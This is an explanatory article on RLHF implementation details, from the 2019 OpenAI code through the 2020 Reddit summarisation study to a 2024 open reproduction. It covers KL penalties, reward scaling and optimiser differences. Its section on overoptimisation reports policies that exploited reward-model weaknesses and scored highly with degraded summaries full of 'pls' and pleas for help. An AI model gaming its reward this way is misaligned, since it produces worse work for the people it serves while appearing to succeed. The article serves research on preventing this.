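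Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 means dividing the logits, the raw numbers that the model turns into token probabilities, by 0.7. The program has to do the same division when it computes probabilities for the KL penalty and PPO's ratio. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.81 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.73 without the division. A program that omits this step trains a different distribution from the one it samples from. When Hugging Face informally tried leaving out the division, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

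The same text must also get the same probability every time. Dropout, a common training technique, prevents this by switching off random parts of the network on each pass. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) point out in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that, with dropout on, PPO's ratio would differ from 1 before the policy had changed, and the KL penalty would be unreliable. The 2019 program and both later reimplementations switch dropout off.

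### Starting weights and the scale of the reward

The reward model's output layer, or head, has one weight for each of the 768 numbers in GPT-2's final internal state. OpenAI draws the initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(768 + 1), or 0.036. If the 768 numbers have a typical size of 1, the initial scores have a standard deviation of about 1.

Hugging Face and Huang et al. both report a misprint in the summarisation paper by Stiennon et al., which gives the distribution as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), without the square root, where d is the size of the internal state. The formula is correct, however, if its second number is the variance, as is usual in this notation, because a variance of 1/(d + 1) is the same as a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). A programmer who copied the number into TensorFlow or PyTorch, whose functions expect a standard deviation, would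 make the weights about 28 times too small at this model size.

In the 2019 code, the value network is an extra head on the policy. The head's weights all start at zero, so its predictions do too. Zero is a reasonable first guess because the program rescales the reward to average zero on the starting model's responses.

The rescaling uses two numbers, a gain and a bias:

reward = gain × raw score + bias.

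The program first sets the gain to 1 and the bias to 0. It samples responses from the starting model (256 in OpenAI's settings) and measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. It then sets the gain to 1/σ and the bias to −μ/σ, which gives the rewards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, if μ is 2 and σ is 4, the gain is 0.25 and the bias is −0.5, so a raw score of 6 becomes 1.

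The program normalizes the reward model's outputs before and after training it. The first pass removes the arbitrary scale of the randomly initialized head, which would otherwise affect how confident the model's first predictions were. Training changes the scale again and can move the zero point. Without the second pass, the strength of the penalty for a given β could vary between runs.

Because of the rescaling, the fixed score of −1 for responses without a full stop in the required place is one standard deviation below the starting model's average. This is a mild penalty, since a well-formed response can get a lower score from the reward model. Before scoring a well-formed response, the program replaces everything after the full stop with padding. Only the token for a plain full stop counts, so a sentence that ends in a question mark does not meet the requirement.

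### The sign of the KL penalty

Hugging Face works through the penalty for the response ", he would" to the prompt "usually". The reference model ρ, which is GPT-2 before this training, gives the three response tokens log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690. The policy π starts out identical to ρ, so the penalty is zero at first. Training then changes the policy's log-probabilities to −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339. Subtracting the reference model's values gives a log(π/ρ) of −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351 for the three tokens.

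The post multiplies these by β and adds them to the reward. Taken literally, this would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues subtract the term in their paper, and OpenAI's code does too, as its logs show. One sentiment sample that vwxyzjn reproduces from those logs has a score of 1.86, a KL of 7.88 and a total reward of 0.68. With β = 0.15, subtraction gives 1.86 − 0.15 × 7.88 = 0.68, whereas addition would give 3.04. The other five samples fit the same formula.

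The table shows the example with β = 0.15 and a score of 0.4.

| Token | log(π/ρ) | Correct reward | Reward with the post's plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| "," | −0.3315 | 0.050 | −0.050 |
| "he" | −0.0426 | 0.006 | −0.006 |
| "would" | 0.6351 | 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305 | 0.4 + 0.095 = 0.495 |
| Whole response | 0.2610 | 0.361 | 0.439 |

The policy is now more likely than the reference model to write this response, so the correct total is below 0.4. With the plus sign, the total is above 0.4, and further drift in the same direction would raise it more.

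### Whitening rewards and advantages

Before each update, the program whitens the token rewards and then the advantages. Whitening subtracts the batch mean from every number and divides by the standard deviation. If the option shift_mean is false, the function then adds the old mean back. OpenAI sets it to false for rewards and true for advantages, so the rewards keep their original mean and the advantages have a mean of zero.

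Hugging Face illustrates this with nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, which have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.258. With the mean restored, the lowest reward becomes 0.05 and the highest 3.15, and the average stays at 1.6. The lowest and highest would be −1.55 and 1.55 if the mean were left at zero.

Neither the paper nor the post explains why the two settings differ, but there are good reasons. If the program set the mean reward to zero, the average total reward would be zero in every batch, however much the policy had improved, and the value network would have no stable quantity to predict. But an advantage is already measured relative to an expectation. Centring the advantages makes each update raise the probability of tokens that did better than the batch average and lower the probability of the others.

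Whitening the rewards does not change the balance between score and penalty, because the program has already combined them and divides both by the same number. Restoring the mean adds the same constant to every token's reward. This is harmless when all responses have 24 tokens, but if lengths vary, it could favour long or short responses.

TensorFlow and PyTorch also compute variance differently. TensorFlow divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, and PyTorch by default divides by one less. For the nine rewards above, the results are 0.0667 and 0.0750. The difference is negligible in a batch with thousands of token rewards, but it matters to anyone checking a rewrite against the original number by number.

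The program also limits changes to the value predictions, using the same idea as PPO's clipping. It compares the new prediction with a copy clipped to within 0.2 of the old one, and trains on whichever has the larger squared error. A prediction that has already moved more than 0.2 towards its target therefore contributes no gradient for that batch.

### The adaptive KL controller

On the style tasks, β starts at 0.15 and changes after every batch:

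new β = β × (1 + e × n / 10,000).

Here n is the number of responses in the batch, and e is the relative error from the target of 6 nats, limited to ±0.2 as in the paper. A measured divergence of 7.88 nats is 31% too high, so e is capped at 0.2. With a batch of 512, β then rises by 1%, from 0.15 to 0.1515. At 5.4 nats, e is −0.1 and β falls to 0.1492. The 10,000 is named the horizon in the code, and a larger value makes β change more slowly.

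The paper's version of the rule uses a constant of 0.1 in place of n / 10,000. The two nearly match at the paper's batch size of 1,024, where n / 10,000 is 0.102, but at the code's batch size of 512 it is only 0.051. Combining the paper's constant with the code's batch size would therefore make the controller react about twice as strongly to each batch.

Samples logged by the reimplementation show that the controller adjusted β during training. Solving score − β × KL = total for β gives about 0.165 on sentiment and 0.37 on descriptiveness. On both tasks, the KL divergence must have been above 6 nats for much of the run.

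The controller adjusts β in response to the divergence between the current policy and the reference model, as in PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, a later version of the same code. Hugging Face mistakenly describes it as responding to the divergence between the current policy and the previous one. The two quantities are easy to confuse because PPO programs log them under similar names. The divergence between successive policies is usually a small fraction of a nat, so a controller with a target of 6 nats for it would keep lowering β until there was almost no penalty.

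Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that most developers have gone back to a small fixed β, and that Hugging Face deleted the controller that varied β when it rewrote TRL, its reinforcement learning library. TRL now sets β to 0.05 and leaves reward whitening off by default, according to Hugging Face's current documentation, *PPO Trainer*. Many recipes for training on tasks whose answers a program can check have no KL penalty. ByteDance's *Source code for verl.trainer.ppo.core_algos* shows that verl, another widely used library, still includes the 2019 rule, line for line, as an option.

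### Settings that differ between the paper and the code

The public settings also differ from those in the paper. In *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, the blogger gwern (2019) adapted the program to compose folk tunes, and the lines deleted from its settings file contain many of OpenAI's original settings.

| Style-task setting | Paper | Public code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 774M, fine-tuned on BookCorpus | 124M, pretrained |
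| Reward model batch size | 8 | 32 |
| Reward model learning rate | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PPO episodes | 2 million | 1 million |
| PPO batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| PPO learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| KL target, sentiment | 10 nats | 6 nats |
| KL target, descriptiveness | 6 nats | 6 nats |

Both versions process about 1,950 batches, since the code halves both the batch size and the number of episodes. The code also lowers the learning rates of the reward model and the policy steadily to zero during training. The different KL target for sentiment affects results most directly, because a policy allowed to drift 10 nats can reach a higher reward than one limited to 6. The paper's win rates are therefore not a fair comparison for a sentiment policy trained with the public settings.

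Notes on the code can be wrong. In a comment, gwern gives OpenAI's PPO learning rate as 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the deleted line just above it has 1 × 10⁻⁵. The 2019 paper's reward model loss is also missing a minus sign, which Huang and colleagues restore.

Hugging Face found one probable bug in the original code. Each of the eight GPU processes uses its own random seed to generate different responses, but they all appear to shuffle the prompts with the same seed.

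### Two versions of Adam

After matching all these details, the researchers still got larger policy updates at the start of training than OpenAI's program did. They traced the difference to the Adam optimiser, which TensorFlow and PyTorch implement differently.

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. One, m, averages the gradient, and the other, v, averages its square:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient

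v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × gradient².

It moves the parameter by roughly the learning rate α times m/√v, so parameters with small and large gradients move by similar amounts. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero and damps the step when the gradient is tiny. Both averages start at zero and are too low at first, so Adam corrects them at step t by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ. PyTorch applies the corrections before adding ε:

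step = α × [m / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)] / (√(v / (1 − 0.999ᵗ)) + ε).

Write c for √(1 − 0.999ᵗ). Multiplying the numerator and denominator by c gives

PyTorch: step = α × [c / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)] × m / (√v + c × ε).

TensorFlow uses a shortcut from the original Adam paper that leaves ε uncorrected:

TensorFlow: step = α × [c / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)] × m / (√v + ε).

The formulas differ only in the factor c in front of ε. At step 1, c is √0.001, or 0.032, so with ε set to 10⁻⁵ in both libraries, PyTorch's effective value is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, while TensorFlow's is 10⁻⁵. PyTorch's value rises to 3 × 10⁻⁶ by step 100 and 8 × 10⁻⁶ by step 1,000. No single setting of ε in PyTorch can reproduce TensorFlow's behaviour, because c changes at every step.

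The effect is largest for parameters with small gradients. At step 1 the formulas simplify to α × g / (|g| + 10⁻⁵) for PyTorch and α × g / (|g| + 0.00032) for TensorFlow, where α is the learning rate and g is the gradient. For a gradient of 0.01, both move the parameter by nearly the full learning rate. For a gradient of 10⁻⁵, PyTorch moves it by half the learning rate and TensorFlow by 3% of it.

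To measure the consequences, Hugging Face recorded prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program. It then trained on them with PyTorch's Adam and, separately, with a custom version that follows TensorFlow's formula. The table compares the policies after the first two epochs.

| Measurement | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the policy before the update | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
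| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Mean probability ratio | 1.005 | 1.011 | 1.004 |

With PyTorch's Adam, one token became 1.81 times as likely, and another fell to 40% of its earlier probability. The custom version brought every measurement close to OpenAI's, which is strong evidence that the optimiser caused the difference. However, the mean ratio hardly changed, so all three runs would pass the TRL documentation's recommended check that it stays near 1.0. The variance of the ratios, which TRL also logs, is a better warning sign because it was seven times as high with PyTorch's Adam as in OpenAI's program.

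The harm depended on model size. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the two optimisers performed roughly the same over a full run. With GPT-2 XL, the largest version, PyTorch's Adam caused much larger early spikes in both the score and the KL divergence, especially on sentiment. In one run the divergence reached 17.5 nats, almost three times the target. Hugging Face took this as a sign of overoptimisation, but it relied on training measurements, and nobody compared the text generated by the finished policies. The researchers also suggested, without testing the idea, that the overly large updates might help explain why some RLHF runs report a negative KL divergence. The true divergence can't be negative, although an estimate from samples can be.

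### The summary tasks

Huang, Liu and von Werra did not reproduce the 2019 summarization results. A training run with OpenAI's program took almost four days, or about $3,000 at Amazon's price, and used only around 30% of the GPUs' capacity. Training was also brittle. The reward rose, but unlike the 2019 policy, theirs did not learn to copy whole sentences while skipping uninformative openings. The sample summaries suggested that it had overfitted to the reward model. Some of the original data was missing and their model was much smaller than the one in the 2019 paper, so the failure does not show that the 2019 results were wrong.

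## Summarising Reddit posts with GPT-3-style models (2020)

The 2019 policy copied sentences because labellers rewarded copying. When Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries in 2020, they trained their labellers closely and checked their choices throughout the project. They also used larger models, built like OpenAI's GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion (6.7B) parameters. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the ones the posters had written, and this time copying does not explain the preference. In the 6.7B policy's summaries, 46% of word pairs also appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the 6.7B supervised model.

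### What changed

| | 2019 summary runs | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Policy starts from | pretrained model, in most runs | supervised model |
| Labellers pick | the best of four summaries | the better of two |
| Labels arrive | mostly while PPO is running | in batches between PPO runs |
| Value network | extra output on the policy | separate model that starts as a copy of the reward model |
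| Summary length | up to 75 tokens | under 48 tokens |

The researchers started from about 3 million Reddit posts. They removed duplicates, kept only forums that general readers could understand, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. This left 287,790 posts for PPO, which needs no reference summaries. For supervised training they kept 123,169 posts whose own summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range that limits the effect of length on labellers' choices. About two thirds of these posts concern relationships.

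Because so much changed at once, the results do not show how much each change contributed. A peer reviewer quoted on NeurIPS's review page for *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) asked whether the researchers had compared batched collection with online collection. The published paper does not include this comparison. It supports the separate value network with a higher score from the reward model, not with labellers' preferences.

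### Training the labellers

According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the project hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed one incentive to rush. During paid training, new labellers learned which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers.

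Before reading a post, each labeller wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeller then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The reward model's loss ignores this confidence and uses only which summary the labeller preferred.

Labellers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. Random choice would give 50% agreement, compared with 25% for the four-way choices used in 2019. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, agreement between labellers and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from 17% in 2019 to 54% in 2020, while agreement among researchers hardly changed, from 48% to 46%. The 2020 figures exclude pairs on which either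 person was indifferent, which probably raises them somewhat.

Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labellers agreed with researchers on 73% of all training comparisons. Much of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the task, since researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Discarding low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and discarding labels from the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

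Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined this further using comparisons from the same dataset that several people had judged. For example, labellers split 11 to 11 over two similar summaries of a post about a road trip, but all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. The researchers made four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with a spread of agreement levels similar to the original dataset's, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the least accurate.

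It is unsurprising that the low-agreement set failed, since an even split doesn't show which summary is better. The high-agreement set has a subtler weakness, because people tend to agree when one summary is obviously worse. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial features. On news summaries, the high-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with expert ratings of factual consistency but only 0.35 with ratings of coherence. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels had correlations of 0.35 for consistency and 0.54 for coherence.

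The advantage of training on comparisons with a spread of agreement levels, rather than only high agreement, is uncertain because the test comparisons were a random sample and so resembled the spread more closely. The spread also gave the best results when the researchers used the reward models to train summarisers, but they judged those summarisers by ROUGE scores, which often differ from human judgements.

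### Comparisons and settings

Each new reward model trained on all the labels collected so far.

| Reward model | Size | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3B | 10,790 |
| Second | 6.7B | 41,914 |
| Third | 1.3B and 6.7B | 47,145 |
| Final | 1.3B and 6.7B | 64,709 |

These totals are sums of the batches listed in the paper's appendix. The last total is 123 short of the 64,832 comparisons that OpenAI released. About 44% of the pairs include a human-written summary, and 23% include at least one summary from a policy trained with PPO. Other summaries came from supervised models or best-of-n sampling. The researchers had no systematic plan for choosing which models to sample from, and thought a simpler procedure would probably work as well.

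To check whether labellers' standards were drifting, OpenAI had them compare the same supervised model's summaries with the human-written ones in most batches. The result stayed roughly constant. OpenAI also released its 1.3-billion-parameter models, which Huang and colleagues later outperformed with openly trained models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

| Setting | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
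| Supervised learning rate | 6.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.83 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reward model learning rate | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reward model batch size | 64 | 64 |
| PPO learning rate | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PPO batch size | 512 | 256 |
| PPO episodes | 1 million | 1 million |
| β | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence of the final policy | 18 nats | 14 nats |

The supervised model and the reward model each trained for one pass over their data. PPO made four passes over each batch, with λ = 0.95. The order of the data and the random starting weights of the output layer affected the reward model's accuracy, so the researchers trained 3 to 10 versions with different seeds and kept the best. PPO training of the 6.7B policy took about 320 GPU-days.

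Two details could mislead anyone copying the method. The value of β is not comparable with the 0.03 used for Reddit summaries in 2019, because the earlier program also rescaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1. The conference version by Stiennon and colleagues omits the minus sign from the equation for the reward model's loss, as does the 2019 paper, but their longer version includes it.

### Results on Reddit posts

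Labellers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written ones on 61% of posts. A supervised model ten times its size scored 43%. The 6.7B policy scored 70%, according to OpenAI.

Some of this advantage came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the length limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the labeller's choice from the pair of models being compared and the log of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that log to zero gives the expected result for summaries of equal length. The correction lowered the 6.7B policy's win rate from 70% to about 65%. Length accounts for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

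The regression assumes that extra length helps every model equally, which may not be true. But the researchers also compared summaries of similar length directly, and the 6.7B policy beat the supervised model at every length.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the 6.7B policy's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the 6.7B supervised model's and 23% for the human-written ones. The policies improved most on coverage of the post's important points, but also on accuracy and coherence.

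The reference summaries are a modest standard to beat, because Reddit users write them casually. The study also doesn't test whether comparing summaries is the best use of labellers' time. Collecting the data took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to have labellers spend the same time writing good summaries for supervised training. The supervised models were also at a small disadvantage because they trained with lower-precision weights than the policies. The researchers estimated that this mattered less than a 20% difference in model size.

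### Transfer to news articles

The researchers then had the Reddit-trained models summarise CNN/DM news articles without further training, and labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The table compares these summaries with others, including those of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on news.

| Source of the summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, pretrained only | 142 | 4.60 |
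| 6.7B, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B policy, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The model trained on Reddit summaries with supervised learning scored lower on news articles than the model that was only pretrained. The policy trained with the reward model did much better, and nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Something the reward model had learned about summaries therefore carried over to a different kind of text.

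OpenAI went further and reported that the policy's news summaries rated higher than the references after controlling for length, but the evidence for this is weaker. The policy's ratings rose by 0.87 points per 100 extra characters, a trend that would give about 6.5 at the references' average length of 314 characters. However, the policy's summary lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so hardly any were that long. Nobody knows whether the policy could write summaries of that length with the same quality.

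### Tests of the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size by about 1.8. At these rates, increasing the model size from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters would add about 4.3 points. Matching that gain with data alone would take about 15 times as many comparisons, if the trend continued that far.

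The next table gives the share of pairs on which each method picked the same summary as a labeller. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a method could not succeed just by recognising the better model.

| Method | 1.3B supervised model | 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B policy | News, 6.7B supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
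| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |

The larger reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did. All the methods except length did worst on the policy's own summaries, which had already been through optimisation and left fewer obvious differences to detect. (The paper's main text gives the 1.3B reward model 62.4% on news, but in the appendix that is the figure for length.)

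Other tests used altered summaries. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. They also asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, while people who had not made the edits preferred it in 84.1%. But when an edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. The appendix gives slightly different figures for these edits, 66.0% and 76.2%, and reports that the model matched people, at about 89%, on edits that lengthened a summary. The error is therefore specific to improvements that shorten a summary, which the reward model undervalues.

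In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on deliberately bad summaries. One test added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where writers are not asking for advice. The 1.3B reward model preferred the version with the question 66% of the time, while the 6.7B model did so 25% of the time. The larger model did worse on another test, preferring a post's title to the same title repeated twice in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

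### Selecting summaries by ROUGE

A measure can match human judgements of ordinary summaries and still fail when a system optimises it. The researchers tested this with best-of-n sampling, drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3B supervised model and keeping the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on a reward model. Labellers' preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked at a smaller n, and at a much lower level, than for those selected by the reward models.

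The optimisation in this experiment is much weaker than PPO can achieve, because even 2,048 samples correspond to only 6.6 nats of KL divergence. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked what would happen if reinforcement learning used ROUGE as its reward. Böhm and colleagues had compared ROUGE with a learned reward in this way for news summaries in 2019, on a smaller scale, and the learned reward did better there too.

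### When a higher score means a worse summary

To find out how far they could optimise against the reward model, the researchers trained a series of policies on its third 1.3B version, varying β. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Small changes in β had a large effect on how far the policy ended from the supervised model, which was 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05.

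Light optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that labellers liked more, as the model predicted. With stronger optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. This was the first overoptimisation curve for summaries based on human judgements. Later researchers fitted formulas to such curves using a simulated labeller. OpenAI reports that the best summaries scored about as high as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones, and that scores far above that level were a warning sign of overoptimisation.

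The most extreme policy drifted about 250 nats. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight of its published samples contain "negatively effecting" and "pls", and most end with a plea for help, but the samples still convey roughly what each post was about. The pleas resemble the irrelevant question that the final 1.3B reward model favoured in the altered-summary test, which suggests that the policy was exploiting a similar weakness in the earlier version of the reward model.

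Collecting comparisons in batches can correct such errors. Nearly half of the comparisons added for the final reward model were between two summaries from the same policy, either the one at 9.4 nats or the one at 19 nats. The final model therefore learned from labellers' judgements of text that the earlier model had scored without having such judgements to learn from. Stiennon and colleagues published the PPO curve only for the earlier model, so it is unknown how much further a policy could safely optimise against the final one.

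## Reproducing the Reddit summary results on open models (2024)

OpenAI published the comparisons from its 2020 study, its 1.3B models and the code for running them, but not the training code. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the whole procedure in 2024, inferring the missing steps from the paper, the released code and the behaviour of the released models. They used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. As in 2020, the larger models' summaries beat those written by Reddit users more often. They also ran every stage with four random seeds, and two of the four policies at the smallest size failed badly.

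### One learning rate for every stage

Stiennon and colleagues had searched for a separate learning rate for each stage. Huang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ throughout, which is lower than any of the 2020 rates. They trained the supervised model for one pass over 116,722 posts in batches of 128, and the reward model for one pass over 92,858 comparisons in batches of 64. The final reward models of 2020 had about 28,000 fewer comparisons, so the two projects differ in data as well as in starting model. PPO used these settings:

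| PPO setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 |
| Batch size | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 |
| Mini-batches per pass | 1 |
| Optimiser | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶, falling linearly |
| β | 0.05 |
| Discount factor | 1.0 (no discounting) |
| λ | 0.95 |
| Clipping range, policy | 0.2 |
| Clipping range, value predictions | 0.2 |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.1 |
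| Sampling temperature | 0.7 |
| Response length | 53 tokens |

Training for a million episodes uses each of the 116,722 posts about 8.6 times. The program uses every post once in random order, then reshuffles and starts again. Huang and colleagues call this reuse an educated guess about the 2020 runs. Stiennon and colleagues had a larger set of posts for PPO, which a million episodes would cover about 3.5 times.

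A single learning rate makes the procedure easy to copy, and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) reused the same reward model and PPO settings with the 1B Pythia model. But one rate is unlikely to be best for every case. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, some on Reddit summaries with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. PPO's best learning rate was 10⁻⁶ with a learned reward and 10⁻⁷ with a rule-based reward on the same task.

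### Preparing the posts and summaries

Each prompt contains the forum's name, the title, the post and finally "TL;DR:", and may not exceed 512 tokens. If it is too long, the program removes the post's last paragraph, so that the text doesn't stop mid-sentence. This can remove much more than necessary. In the paper's example, a prompt of 519 tokens shrinks to 449 and loses the end of the story.

The prompt has no space after the colon, and every summary begins with a space. Tokenizers of this kind usually join a space to the word after it, so a word with a space in front is a different token from the same word without one. If the prompt ended in a space, the model would have to continue with a kind of token it rarely saw in that position during pretraining. Huang and colleagues warn that this can produce strange output.

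Each summary ends with an EOS token, and a separate padding token fills the rest of the sequence. Many programs use EOS as the padding token instead. Because supervised training leaves padding out of the loss, those programs also leave out the real EOS, and the model never learns to stop. It writes until it reaches the length limit, which could worsen RLHF's tendency to produce long responses. The 2020 models used GPT's end-of-text token as EOS. Huang and colleagues suspect that another special token would work equally well, as long as every summary ends with it.

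The limit of 53 tokens corresponds to the 2020 limit of 48, because the same reference summaries take up to 48 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and up to 53 with Pythia's. Keeping the limit at 48 would cut off some summaries that fit in 2020. The summaries in the comparisons do not have this limit, and the longest has 169 tokens.

For supervised and reward model training, the program pads on the right, after the summary. In PPO it pads the prompts on the left, because padding on the right would separate the post from the summary the policy generates. The reward model therefore receives a different layout in PPO than in its own training, so the program has to adjust the mask that hides the padding. With this adjustment, the 6.9B reward model's scores under the two layouts differed by only 0.0005 on average.

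Dropout, which can change the probability a model gives to the same text, is off in all three stages, as in the 2019 code. Low-precision arithmetic can have the same effect. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) compares the probabilities a model computes while writing a response with those it computes for the same tokens during training. Before the first update, PPO's ratio of the two should be exactly 1. In an example with 32-bit numbers, it was within 0.00002 of 1 for every token. With bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Huang and colleagues used in training, it ranged from 0.89 to 1.09. In practice, clipping removed the gradient from about 3% of the data in each PPO batch, which Hugging Face attributed to these rounding errors.

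### Reading the score at the EOS token

The reward model starts from the supervised model, with a new output layer. Huang and colleagues set this layer's random weights as in the 2019 code, not by the formula in the 2020 paper, which they consider a misprint. In the 6.9B model, using the printed value as a standard deviation would make these weights 64 times too small.

The reward model outputs a score at every token, but the loss uses only the score at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The other scores are untrained and almost always negative. For one summary by a 1B policy, the published scores before EOS range from −7.04 to 0.24, while the score at EOS is 0.65. A program that reads the wrong position will therefore return a plausible but meaningless reward.

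To find the right position, the program looks for the first padding token after the prompt and steps back one token. This is a second reason to keep EOS and padding separate. If they were the same token, the search would stop at EOS and step back to the last word of the summary.

After training, the program scores the reference summaries and changes the output layer's bias so that their average score is 0, as Stiennon and colleagues did. The zero point matters because PPO gives unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1. The four 2.8B reward models had an average validation score of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds, apparently measured before this correction. Without the correction, −1 could have been a harsh penalty with one seed and a generous score with another.

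### Summaries with no ending

During PPO, the policy always generates 53 tokens, even if it produces EOS earlier. The program then replaces everything after the first EOS with padding. If there is no EOS, the program replaces the reward model's score with −1. This avoids using a score the reward model wasn't trained to produce and encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

Huang and colleagues inferred the −1 rule from OpenAI's released model, which always ended its summaries in under 48 tokens, and from the 2019 program, which gave −1 to responses without a full stop in the required place. They suspect that the 2020 program similarly penalized summaries without an EOS token.

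The rule has a weakness, because a score of −1 penalizes an unfinished summary only if it would otherwise have scored higher. In the paper's samples, a 6.9B reward model scored two of the 1B supervised model's summaries at −3.4 and −4.0. A policy that wrote summaries this bad would gain more than two points by not ending them. The trained models still learned to end their summaries, probably because good summaries score well above −1.

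Other projects handle missing endings in different ways. Lambert also recommends scoring only at EOS and penalising responses that run too long. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, adopts many of the details that Huang and colleagues documented but sets the penalty at −10, so the model gains much less from leaving a response unfinished. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) changes the last token of a truncated response to EOS. The score then comes from the kind of token the reward model was trained on, but the text before it may stop mid-sentence.

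Hugging Face's TRL library has scored unfinished responses in two ways. *PPOv2 Trainer*, the documentation for the first version based on this work, describes an option to replace the score with a fixed value. The current documentation describes subtracting a fixed amount instead. With subtraction, a summary that scores below −1 no longer gains by being unfinished and having its score replaced with −1. But the score again comes from a position where the reward model was never trained, and the penalty is off unless the user sets it.

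### Starting the value network from the reward model

Huang and colleagues initialize the value network as a copy of the reward model, as the 2020 work did, and cite earlier work in which this improved the first policy updates and reduced drift. Lambert lists two other ways to initialize it: from the supervised model with a random output layer, or with entirely random weights, which takes longer to train.

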